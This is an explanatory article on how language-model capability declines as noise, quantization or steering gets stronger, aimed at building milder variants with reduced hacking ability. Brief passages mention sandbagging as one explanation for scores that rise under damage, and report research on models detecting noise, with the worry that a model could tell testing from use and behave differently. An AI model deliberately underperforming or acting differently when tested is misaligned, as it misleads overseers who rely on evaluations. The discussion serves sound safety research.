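# How neural networks lose capability as an intervention gets stronger: noise, quantization, pruning, steering and compute limits

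## What a dose-response curve is, and why it matters for weakening a model

A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the amount of a substance. Pharmacologists use it to describe the effects of drugs, and the same kind of plot can show how a trained neural network's abilities change as an intervention on it gets stronger. Engineers can add random noise to the numbers inside the network, store those numbers less precisely, delete parts of the network, push its internal activity in a chosen direction, or cap the computation it may spend on a problem. Each of these interventions can be made weaker or stronger, and the network can lose capability gradually.

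A dose-response curve is useful for building a milder variant of a model, one that keeps most of its usefulness while one hazardous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, stays at a lower, known level. Developers have begun to try this. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. It also added filters that block high-risk requests. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (2026) that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI also have reduced offensive abilities.

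Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The failure rate thus doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. The weakened model still beat its predecessor, so its ability was reduced only relative to what it would have been without the measures. Two scores are not enough to tell whether twice as much filtering would have brought the score to 70% or to 20%, or how much filtering it would have taken to harm ordinary programming.

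### Dose and response

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. The model processes text as tokens, each about the size of a word or part of a word. It combines the weights with the input to compute more numbers, called activations, which differ for every input. At each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

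Loss measures how good those probabilities are. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. These values are averaged over many tokens, and lower is better. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.2, or about 11%, for the correct token. Benchmark accuracy is a coarser measure, the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. On questions with four options, random guessing gets about 25% right.

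The dose is the strength of an intervention, such as the size of the noise, the number of bits removed, the share of weights deleted, the steering coefficient, or the number of tokens withheld. The response is the capability measured at that dose, usually as loss or accuracy. A dose-response curve plots the response against the dose over a range wide enough to show the curve's shape.

The dose should be something the experimenter sets, such as the amount of noise added. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which fits a logistic dose-response model to interventions on language models, first used the change in the model's output as the dose, but abandoned that measure because the change is itself a consequence of the intervention. If the same amount of noise barely affects one model and severely damages another, an axis that shows only the damage will hide that difference.

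### The four-parameter logistic

Pharmacologists often summarise a curve with four numbers. For a response that falls as the dose rises, the formula is

$$R(d) = F + \frac{C - F}{1 + (d/m)^{h}}$$

where *d* is the dose and *R(d)* the response. *C* is the ceiling, *F* the floor, *m* the midpoint and *h* the slope. At zero dose the response equals *C*, at *d = m* it lies exactly halfway between ceiling and floor, and at very large doses it approaches *F*.

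The ceiling is the untouched model's score, and the floor is the score that remains under the strongest intervention. On a four-option test, we would expect a floor near 25%, the score from random guessing. A floor well above that would mean that part of the ability survives however strong the intervention is.

The midpoint, which pharmacologists call the EC50, measures how much of the intervention the ability withstands, which makes comparisons possible. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) borrows the idea to define a model's capacity as the load (for instance, the number of rules the model must hold at once) at which the probability of a correct response falls to a chosen level. It also cites the standard practice of comparing two substances by the ratio of such doses. One could compare a model's hacking and essay writing in the same way.

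A steeper slope leaves the developer less room for error. Reducing the ability above the floor from 90% to 10% of its full value takes an 81-fold increase in dose if *h* is 1, a threefold increase if *h* is 4, and an increase of about 55% if *h* is 10. Suppose accuracy has a ceiling of 90% and a floor of 25%, and the developer aims for the midpoint but uses a dose 10% too high. Accuracy will be about 3 points below the target if *h* is 2, and about 14 points below if *h* is 10.

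The formula is a convenient description, but nothing in the theory of neural networks guarantees that it will fit. It suits accuracy better than loss, because loss has no fixed upper limit. Its curve can only rise or only fall, not do both.

### Four shapes

The most convenient curve for a developer is a smooth decline, where each increase in dose removes a little more of the ability and the developer can reach any intermediate level. A cliff, which corresponds to a large *h* in the formula, is a narrow range of doses in which most of the ability disappears. Intermediate levels still exist in theory, but one copy of a model could keep most of the ability while a nearly identical copy loses it.

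In uneven collapse, different abilities of one model fail at clearly different doses. This helps in making a milder variant if the hazardous abilities fail before the useful ones, and hurts if they fail after. Uneven collapse is easy to miss, as an experiment with steering, the addition of a fixed vector to a model's activations, shows. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), models stood in for survey respondents while steering pushed them towards gratitude or towards a sense of lacking control. Answers to the question that checked for the intended feeling shifted steadily with the dose. At the strongest dose, though, software could parse only 72% of the answers in the gratitude condition and 77% in the other. An analyst who looked only at the readable answers would have seen the intended effect grow and missed the model's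 declining ability to give a usable answer.

A non-monotone response rises over part of the range and falls over another, so no choice of the four parameters can fit it. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) plots how much steering changes the behaviour it targets as the steering gets stronger. The effect grows at every step in several models, levels off in Gemma-2-9B-it, and falls slightly at the largest strength in Mistral's Nemo models. These curves measure a targeted behaviour rather than a capability. When a *capability* score rises under a damaging intervention, one possible reason is that the model had been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and the damage disrupted whatever held the score down.

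### How a score can create a cliff

Some cliffs come from how answers are scored. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, an answer counts as correct only if every step is right, and errors at different steps are independent. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the whole answer is right about 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 0.95 per step, it is right about 8% of the time, so a drop of four percentage points in per-step accuracy removes most of the score.

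Loss barely registers the same change. If each step is one token, the loss per token is −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.010 in the first case and −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.051 in the second. For an answer of *n* tokens with equal loss *L* on each, accuracy is

$$A = (e^{-L})^{n} = e^{-nL}$$

so at 50 tokens accuracy halves every time the loss rises by about 0.014, and at 200 tokens it halves with every rise of about 0.0035.

| Success per step | Loss per token | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
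|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

Down each column, the same small loss of per-step accuracy looks worse as the answer gets longer. If per-step accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.95, a developer who tested the weakened model only on 50-step problems would correctly report a sharp drop, while one who tested it on single steps would correctly report a slight decline.

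A pass mark can similarly make a gradual change look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a hidden score changes gradually but the benchmark records only whether it exceeds a threshold, so the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.

For hazardous abilities, a low score on a long task can make a model look safer than it is. A model that scores near zero on a 50-step attack may still get 95% of the steps right. A person who corrects the remaining 5%, or a program that detects failed steps and repeats them, could recover much of the ability that the score suggests is gone. The independence assumption fails in such cases.

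### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers also ran into this problem when studying how abilities appear as models grow. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that extrapolating from small models would not have predicted such abilities. If they were right, abilities might also disappear without warning as a model is weakened.

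Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), traced most of the suddenness to the metric. Their model is the multi-step calculation above, with per-token loss falling smoothly as models grow. They acknowledge that tokens are not independent and use the formula as an approximation. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, they found that more than 92% of the abilities earlier work had labelled emergent appeared under one of two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, the other only if the correct option has the highest probability. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's outputs on multiplication and addition problems by edit distance, which roughly counts the wrong tokens, performance rose steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept accuracy as the metric but generated more test questions,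 the small models that had seemed to fail completely turned out to perform slightly above chance.

Even if all of this is true, the smooth metric may not be the right one. If the correct sum is 4,812, an answer of 1,812 has only one wrong digit, but it is off by 3,000 and useless to anyone who needs the sum. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore leaves open whether an ability still counts as emergent when it jumps under a pass/fail score but climbs gradually under a finer one.

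Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by plotting benchmark scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with equal loss scored about equally, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were two sets of examination questions (MMLU and C-Eval) and two of school mathematics, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. For the examination questions, the threshold still appeared with continuous metrics such as the probability given to the correct option.

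Du and colleagues found a curve that bends and then rises gradually, which is milder than a cliff. They also studied models in training, and a finished model that noise has pushed back up to a loss of 2.2 may not behave like a half-trained model with the same loss. The 2.2 figure is also specific to one corpus and one way of splitting text into tokens. Still, smaller experiments in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) showed a similar pattern. Models of several sizes acquired the ability to continue a recalled sequence at about the same loss, and a related ability at a different loss.

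*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored small models trained on addition by a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, averaged over the test set. The scores still fell into two separate groups, so thresholding alone did not cause the split between success and failure. This matters for forecasting because, when results divide this way, the average over runs can be a score that no single run produces.

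The debate was still unsettled in late 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the metric explanation as the main challenge to emergence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that explanation for some of the reported cases but reject it for others, because sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics and in the internal representations of single training runs. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism. They also explain that if a model learns many small skills suddenly but at different times, because some come up more often in the training text, the combined loss still falls smoothly. Similarly, as a model is damaged, its overall loss could rise smoothly even if individual skills fail suddenly. A gradual rise in overall loss is therefore weak evidence about any one ability, and a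 developer concerned about hacking has to measure that ability directly.

### What "predictable" must mean

A dose-response curve can be smooth and still be unpredictable, if the next copy of the model gives a different smooth curve. For a milder variant, predictability has to mean that the same dose causes the same loss of capability, within a stated margin, when circumstances change. This should hold across random seeds, the starting values that determine which noise a computer draws or how a training run unfolds. It should hold across tasks and contexts, so that an effect measured on short English prompts also applies to long documents. The hardest requirement is consistency across models, which would let a developer calibrate a dose on one model and apply it to the next.

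A dose-response curve should also predict the response at doses nobody has tested. The only convincing check is to fit the curve on some doses, predict the response at another, and then measure it. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that call software tools, is careful not to extrapolate. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, it selected the highest strength it had tried, and it makes no claim about an optimum beyond the tested range.

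Moonshot's comparison shows how far current practice is from this. Even if we use the unfiltered model's score as the ceiling and assume a floor of zero, infinitely many combinations of midpoint and slope fit the single score from the weakened model.

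## Random noise added to weights and activations

Noise is the intervention whose strength is easiest to control. The experimenter sets one number, σ, and the noise affects parts of the network at random. The models in this section are ordinary ones with no known hidden abilities, so their curves show how noise affects a model when there is no hidden ability to reveal.

To add noise to the weights, the experimenter draws a random number for each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it to that weight. About two-thirds of the weights change by less than σ. The experimenter runs the benchmark on the altered model, restores the original weights, and repeats the process with a new random seed. Using several seeds at each σ gives an average score and its spread, and plotting these averages against σ gives the curve.

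Weight noise stays the same for the whole run, so the same damaged network answers every question, whereas activation noise changes constantly. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) add activation noise at every layer and draw new random numbers for each pass through the network. A model with activation noise can therefore fail a question once and get it right on the next attempt, which helps a user who can retry and check the answers. Anyone who runs such a model on their own hardware can also switch the noise off. Weight noise is harder to undo without the original weights or the random seed.

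Adding noise to a layer's weights also adds noise to its activations. If the layer multiplies its input vector *h* by a weight matrix, and each weight gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the error in each output has standard deviation σ‖*h*‖, where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. But once the weight noise is drawn, the same input always gets the same error.

### The small-noise law

For small noise, a standard approximation gives the average damage. Write *w* for the list of all weights, ε for the noise and *L* for the loss. Expanding the loss to second order gives

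$$L(w+\varepsilon) \approx L(w) + \sum_i g_i\,\varepsilon_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,\varepsilon_i\,\varepsilon_j$$

Here *g<sub>i</sub>* is the slope of the loss with respect to weight *i*, and *H<sub>ij</sub>* is the rate at which that slope changes with weight *j*. The matrix of all *H<sub>ij</sub>* is the Hessian.

Now average over many draws. Each ε<sub>i</sub> has mean zero, so the linear term disappears. The noise on one weight is independent of the noise on another, so the products of different ε's also average to zero. Only the squares remain, and each of them averages σ²:

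$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+\varepsilon)] - L(w) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace, tr(*H*), is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, each of which is the curvature of the loss along one weight. Doubling the noise's standard deviation, σ, quadruples the expected rise in loss. The same reasoning applies to any small, independent errors with mean zero, which roughly describes the errors from rounding weights to fewer bits.

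In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-sized model with 127 million weights and recorded its loss under increasing weight noise. Their measurements allow a check of this law, although they did not set out to test it. The last column below takes the measured rise in loss at σ = 0.010 and scales it in proportion to σ².

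| σ | Loss | Measured rise | Rise expected from σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | – | – |
| 0.005 | 3.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 3.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 3.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 4.62 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.030 | 6.08 | 3.03 | 0.72 |
| 0.035 | 7.41 | 4.36 | 0.98 |

The rise in loss quadruples between σ = 0.005 and 0.010, as expected, although the losses are rounded to two decimals, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 9. The trace is roughly 1,600, or about 0.00001 per weight. The measured rise is twice the expected one at σ = 0.020 and four times the expected one at 0.030. Extrapolating from the first two noise levels to 0.030 would give a predicted loss of 3.77, but the measured loss is 6.08. The typical probability of the correct token is therefore about 0.2% instead of the predicted 2.3%.

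The expansion fails because it treats the curvature as constant. Cubic terms also average to zero because the noise is symmetric, so the first correction grows with σ⁴ and soon matters. This correction plausibly arises because errors from the early layers become inputs to later layers, which add errors of their own. At high noise levels, the loss must start to grow more slowly, because a network that is nearly guessing has little capability left to lose. The last step in the table already adds slightly less loss than the step before it.

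### Why the same σ can be a different dose

A value of σ means little unless we know how large the weights are. If a typical weight is 0.2 in one layer and 0.02 in another, noise with σ = 0.01 changes the first by 5% and the second by 50%. In some pairs of layers, multiplying all the weights of the first by ten and dividing those of the second by ten leaves every output unchanged, but the same σ then does a different amount of damage.

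One remedy is to make the noise proportional to each weight. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares proportional and plain noise at successive stages of training, using the critical σ, the noise level at which the loss has risen by a set amount, such as 0.5. With proportional noise, the critical σ mostly fell as a theoretical measure of the model's complexity rose, as the theory predicted. With plain noise the pattern was less clear, probably because the weights changed size during training. But proportional noise barely changes small weights and never changes a weight of exactly zero.

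Training also affects how much noise a model can tolerate. Chen and colleagues trained a second GPT-2-size model with the same design and on the same text, but added noise of σ = 0.01 to the weights during training. Without noise, its loss was slightly worse than the ordinary model's (3.11 against 3.05). At σ = 0.035, its loss rose only to 3.52, while the ordinary model's reached 7.41. The same noise increased the ordinary model's loss about ten times as much, which a developer could not have predicted from the two models' similar noise-free losses.

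### Benchmark scores under noise

Accuracy usually holds up under small amounts of noise, then falls quickly as the noise increases. Chen and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 88% on a test of short programming problems without noise, 86% at σ = 0.002, 80% at 0.003 and 74% at 0.004. The score then dropped to 45% at 0.005, 11% at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. The four-parameter curve drawn through the points at 0.004 and 0.0055 has a steep slope *h* of about 11.

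Chen and colleagues call the flat part a basin and describe scores inside it as literally unchanged. This is true of the model's mathematics and general-knowledge scores up to σ = 0.0015, but it is too strong for programming, where the score had already fallen 8 points at half the noise level that reduced it to zero.

The scoring contributes to this shape. When Chen and colleagues used a benchmark that scores the probabilities the same model gives to answers, rather than the answers it writes, the curve was smooth. They use this to explain why *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) had found only gradual changes in the examination scores of Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat. They also argue that thresholds are only part of the explanation, because noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B often changed their wording but still reached the same conclusion. That is good evidence of robustness, but a pass/fail test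 still has a threshold.

Activation noise gives a similar S-shaped curve. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) scales the noise to the length of the activation vector, so σ = 0.2 means noise a fifth as long as the vector. At that level, accuracy stayed within 2–5% of the score without noise. As the noise increased, accuracy fell steeply and then levelled off near guessing. A sigmoid fitted every model tested with an R² of at least 0.94, and the paper concludes that the degradation is predictable. But R² only measures how closely the curve matches the points used to fit it, not whether anyone could have predicted where the steep drop would occur. The two long flat stretches also make a high R² easy to get.

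Researchers working on analog chips, whose circuits are noisy, already summarise such curves by their midpoint. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (Wang, Borras and colleagues) reports a midpoint of σ = 0.286 for a small image classifier and 1.736 for a version trained with very coarse 8-bit rounding, though the second version had a lower peak accuracy. A midpoint would be just as useful for language models if reported with the scale of the noise.

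Comparisons between models are misleading without that scale. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) adds noise to models that reason by passing activations from one step to the next instead of writing words. The version built on GPT-2 scored 42.3% without noise, 41.9% at σ = 0.5, 39.2% at 1, 30.0% at 1.5 and 18.1% at 2. The version built on LLaMA lost only 2 points at σ = 2. When the noise began at step 3 instead of step 0, the GPT-2 version scored 32.1% at σ = 2. The total amount of noise therefore depends on the number of noisy steps as well as σ, so a long answer may receive more noise than a short one.

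Shahani and Scheutz tested an 8-billion-weight reasoning model, which writes long answers, on 15 problems from a mathematics competition. It solved 4 without noise. With noise, it solved an average of 3.2 over five runs at σ = 0.004, 4.2 at 0.005, 3.8 at 0.006, 1.8 at 0.007 and 0.8 at 0.008. With so few problems, the rise at 0.005 is probably chance. The solutions usually kept their overall plan, and the damage was mostly arithmetic slips and unfinished answers.

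They deliberately left doses that made the text incoherent out of their curves. For each model, they looked for doses large enough to change the score but small enough to keep the text readable. In their tests with harmful requests, they found no such range for Qwen2.5, because the model went straight from coherent refusals to garbled or empty output.

A flat curve can also come from a poor test. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) added noise to the numerical representation of GPT-2's prompts. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by at most 1.31%, and accuracy fell by at most 0.67 points on three tests. Each test had only 100 questions, too few to rule out a loss of several points. On one test with four options per question, GPT-2 scored 25% before any noise was added. That is the score expected from guessing, so the test could not show a loss of capability.

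### Which abilities fail first

Chen and colleagues reported that programming failed at lower noise levels than general knowledge in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and that performance on easy exam questions withstood more noise than performance on hard ones. In models that process images, reading printed text withstood more noise than reasoning about charts. Larger models tolerated more noise. The range over which performance stayed flat was nearly twice as wide in Qwen2.5-32B as in the 7B version, and the 0.5B version had hardly any such range.

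Answer length may partly explain this order, since a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, while a program has many tokens where an error can occur. If so, noise would tend to remove the ability to do long, exacting tasks first, and these include both hacking and ordinary programming. Chen and colleagues did not test the two separately, but I see no reason to expect random noise to remove hacking ability while sparing ordinary programming, as a developer worried about hacking would want.

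Shahani and Scheutz found that activation noise raised the rate of harmful outputs in most of the open-weight models they tested. Noise can therefore weaken a model's refusals and its skill at tasks at different rates.

### Differences between seeds

The linear term in the expansion averages to zero over many seeds, but for a single draw it adds a random amount with standard deviation σ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the vector of slopes. Training brings these slopes close to zero for the training text as a whole, but not for each separate task. So we should expect a given draw of noise to help with some tasks and hurt others, even when the overall loss barely changes.

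In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which had 0.5 to 32 billion weights, by adding random noise to the weights at σ = 0.005. The share of copies that beat the original grew with model size, and on some tasks most copies were more accurate than the original. Gan and Isola then compared 500 noisy copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. Copies that did best on one task often did poorly on another, and this specialisation also grew with model size.

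Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report that different random directions give nearly identical curves. The two findings are compatible if performance collapses at roughly the same noise level for every seed and varies less between seeds below that level. The noise levels themselves are harder to reconcile. At σ = 0.005, where Gan and Isola found many improved copies in the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B model's programming score had already halved in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different tests and may also have added noise to different weights.

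Some of the improvement is only in how answers are formatted. Gan and Isola took the 50 best of 3,000 noisy copies of a 3-billion-weight model and combined their answers to school mathematics problems by vote. Of the gain in accuracy, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had got right but answered in a format the checker rejected, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Gan and Isola do not think the original models were sandbagging, since the gains also appeared in OLMo3-7B, whose training data and methods are public.

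Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left every weight unchanged and added a random bias to the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into token probabilities. With the same selection and voting, this matched or beat full weight noise on most reasoning tasks. Their mathematical analysis also indicates that small weight noise acts mainly by shifting the logits. If so, a lucky seed mostly changes which of its existing answers the model gives, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model has a new skill.

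Selecting the best copies also exaggerates the spread. If 300 equally good copies had a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the best would score about 64% by luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) guards against this by choosing the 20 best of 300 copies on one set of questions and testing them on another. Improvements in school mathematics remained on the second set in 12 of 18 models. The search found no improved copy in any model for the three behaviours that tolerated the narrowest range of changes to the weights.

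A developer who releases one noisy copy as a milder variant therefore can't rely on the average curve alone and has to test that copy on each ability that matters.

### Whether a model can recognise the noise

An intervention used to reduce capability should act only by doing damage. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that noise always meets this condition. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models with 8 to 32 billion weights from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Each prompt contained two sentences. While the model processed one of them, the researchers either added Gaussian noise to its activations or applied dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. The prompt then asked which sentence had been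 disturbed.

Once the noise was strong enough, all four models identified the noisy sentence with about 80% accuracy or higher, compared with 50% for guessing, and the two Qwen models reached 100%. The noise might have led the models to pick the noisy sentence whatever the question, so Fornasiere and colleagues also asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the noisy sentence would have scored 50% on these questions. The models stayed above 95% over a range of noise levels, so they could locate the noise before it impaired simple comprehension.

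That range differed between models. Accuracy on the easy questions first fell below 95% at σ = 0.011 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.105 for Qwen3-14B, 0.24 for Qwen3-32B and 0.66 for Olmo-3.1-32B, a sixtyfold difference between the lowest and highest thresholds.

Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout". As the dose rose across its range, its accuracy went from 96.2% to 99.2% on dropout and from 4.3% to 15.5% on noise. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. The other models showed no comparable pattern. When the prompt first gave nine labelled examples of each type, Qwen3-32B averaged over 70%. With one example of each, swapping the labels "dropout" and "noise" cut its accuracy by up to 21 points, while swapping meaningless labels such as X and Y made little consistent difference. This suggests that the model already associated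 each word with the right disturbance, at least weakly.

If a model can recognise noise, its score under noise could reflect both the damage and a reaction to being tested. Fornasiere and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model might use such signals to tell training from ordinary use and behave differently in each. Their experiments do not show this happening. They asked the model about the noise directly, gave it a clean sentence for comparison, and read only its next token. They did not test whether a model could recognise noise in its weights, which would affect every sentence and leave no clean passage for comparison.

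## Quantization: from 16 bits per weight to 2

Companies usually quantize a model to save memory, and any loss of capability is a side effect. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, the usual precision of a finished model, and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Because so many people run quantized models, researchers have measured the loss across many models, methods and tests. Most models lose little capability at 8 or 4 bits, do noticeably worse at 3, and often fail completely at 2.

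### The arithmetic of rounding

Uniform rounding, the simplest method, moves each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. With *b* bits there are 2<sup>*b*</sup> values, and so 2<sup>*b*</sup> − 1 gaps between them. If the values span the whole range of the weights, the width of each gap, or step, is

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{range}}{2^{b}-1}$$

The error on a weight is at most half a step in either direction. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two neighbouring values, the error averages zero and its variance is

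$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^{2}\,de = \frac{\Delta^{2}}{12}$$

Suppose a set of weights runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and has a standard deviation of 0.03.

| Bits | Values | Step | Typical error (Δ/√12) | Error variance as a share of the weights' variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.006% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.0038 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.029 | 0.0082 | 7.6% |
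| 2 | 4 | 0.067 | 0.019 | 41% |

Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the quantization step 17 times as wide and multiplies the error variance by 289, while going from 4 bits to 2 makes the step only 5 times as wide and multiplies the variance by 25. Yet the first change usually does little harm, and the second often makes the model unusable. The sharp drop in capability is therefore not just a result of measuring quantization in bits. If we plot the scores against error size on a logarithmic scale instead, the flat stretch gets longer and the steep part stays steep.

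Ordinary noise would still cause part of the drop. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the noise variance by 289, but the error at 8 bits is so small that the error at 4 bits is still small. Going from 4 bits to 2 multiplies the variance by another 25, which makes the error large. Under the second-order noise law, the rise in loss is proportional to the variance, so a model whose loss rises by 0.02 at 4 bits should see a rise of about 0.5 at 2 bits. Once the noise was large, the loss of the GPT-2-size model in the previous section rose several times more than this law predicts.

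The nominal number of bits does not fully describe how strongly a model is quantized. Most methods split the weights into groups of, for example, 128 and give each group its own range, so that one unusually large weight makes rounding coarser only within its group. Storing these ranges takes extra memory. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the average as *n* + *m*/*B* bits per weight, for *n*-bit weights in groups of *B* with an *m*-bit scale for each group. A 4-bit format with groups of 64 and 16-bit scales uses 4.25 bits per weight, and a 2-bit format with groups of 32 and the same scales uses 2.5.

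Methods also differ in how they choose the rounded values. Plain rounding treats every weight alike. GPTQ, the most widely used alternative, runs sample text through the model and picks rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible. AWQ rescales parts of each layer before rounding to protect the weights that matter most, and SpQR keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision. None of these methods requires retraining the model.

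### Inside a 2-bit model

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the failure at 2 bits is a more severe form of the damage at 4 bits or a different kind of failure. They quantized Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and had it complete factual statements covering 39 types of relation, such as a country's capital or a person's profession.

Llama remained usable at 4 bits, but it got wrong 2,116 (27%) of the 7,777 facts it had recalled correctly at 16 bits. The share was about 12% for each of three other models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. At 2 bits, Llama's accuracy fell to about zero.

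The wrong answers also differed between 4 and 2 bits. When the 4-bit model was wrong, the correct answer typically still ranked near the top of its possible next tokens, often in the first five. At 2 bits, the correct answer was thousands of places down the ranking, and the model produced common words such as "the" instead.

To find where the model lost the correct answer, Zhou and colleagues converted the activations after each layer into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. In the 4-bit model, the correct answer became more probable in the middle and late layers, even on questions the model answered wrong, but its probability rose less than in the original model. In the 2-bit model, the probability of the correct answer stayed near zero in every layer.

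They then ran a patching test, in which they replaced the quantized model's activations at one layer and one token with those of the 16-bit model while the quantized model processed a question. If this restored the right answer, the rest of the network could still use correct information. In the 4-bit model, patching the last token of the subject (such as the country in a question about its capital) in the early layers considerably raised the probability of the right answer. The same patch did almost nothing in the 2-bit model, so its later layers could not use a correct input.

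Further measurements suggest why. Each layer of Llama contains thousands of gated units, and the sign of a gate's input largely determines whether its unit is active or suppressed. At 2 bits, more than 30% of these signs flipped, where random signs would give 50%. Zhou and colleagues also compared the 1% most active units in the original and 2-bit models. Only about 18% of the units on each list were also on the other (an overlap of about 0.1, measured as shared units divided by all units on either list). The cosine similarity between the layers' original and quantized outputs (1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one) was about 0.8 at 4 bits and near zero at 2 bits.

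Zhou and colleagues conclude that quantized networks fail in two ways. In *signal degradation*, typical at 4 bits, the network still computes the same way, but accumulated error makes the result less accurate. In *computation collapse*, typical at 2 bits, the network's components stop working and the information disappears in the early layers.

### Repairing the damage

If this distinction is right, small fixes should help in the first case and fail in the second. For Llama at 4 bits, Zhou and colleagues kept the first two layers at 8 bits, which raised the average to 4.25 bits per weight. They then found the layer at which the model was most confident and amplified that layer's contribution to the final answer. Neither step involved training. On the 2,116 facts that the 4-bit model had got wrong, the first step brought accuracy to 68%, and both steps brought it to 75%. In the other three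 models, similar repairs recovered between 64% and 81% of the lost facts.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the repair. The test contains only facts that this 4-bit model got wrong, so its starting score had to be 0%. Many of those facts were probably borderline cases that a different rounding might have got right. When Zhou and colleagues quantized Llama to 4 bits with AWQ instead of GPTQ, it recalled 28% of the same facts without any repair, which gives an idea of how many were borderline. Measured from 28% instead of 0%, the gain to 75% is still large.

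At 2 bits, neither protecting weights nor EoRA, a more advanced method that adds a small correction to each layer, restored the model's capability. Zhou and colleagues infer that repairing a collapsed model requires retraining.

### Two mechanisms or one steep curve

Results at two bit-widths are not enough to establish two mechanisms. A 4-bit model and a 2-bit model would also look different in kind if capability and every internal measurement declined along a single steep but smooth curve, with the 4-bit model near the top and the 2-bit model near the bottom. Distinguishing a smooth decline from a change in mechanism requires measurements at bit-widths between 2 and 4.

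Zhou and colleagues provide some in their 3-bit results. They tested Llama on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers the model has to write out. The last column of the table shows the 2-bit score that the four-parameter curve from the first section predicts when we fit it to the other scores, using the typical error of uniform rounding as the dose. The ceiling is the 16-bit score, and the floor is 25% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K.

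| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits, measured | 2 bits, from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 24.2% | 29% |
| GSM8K | 56.8% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

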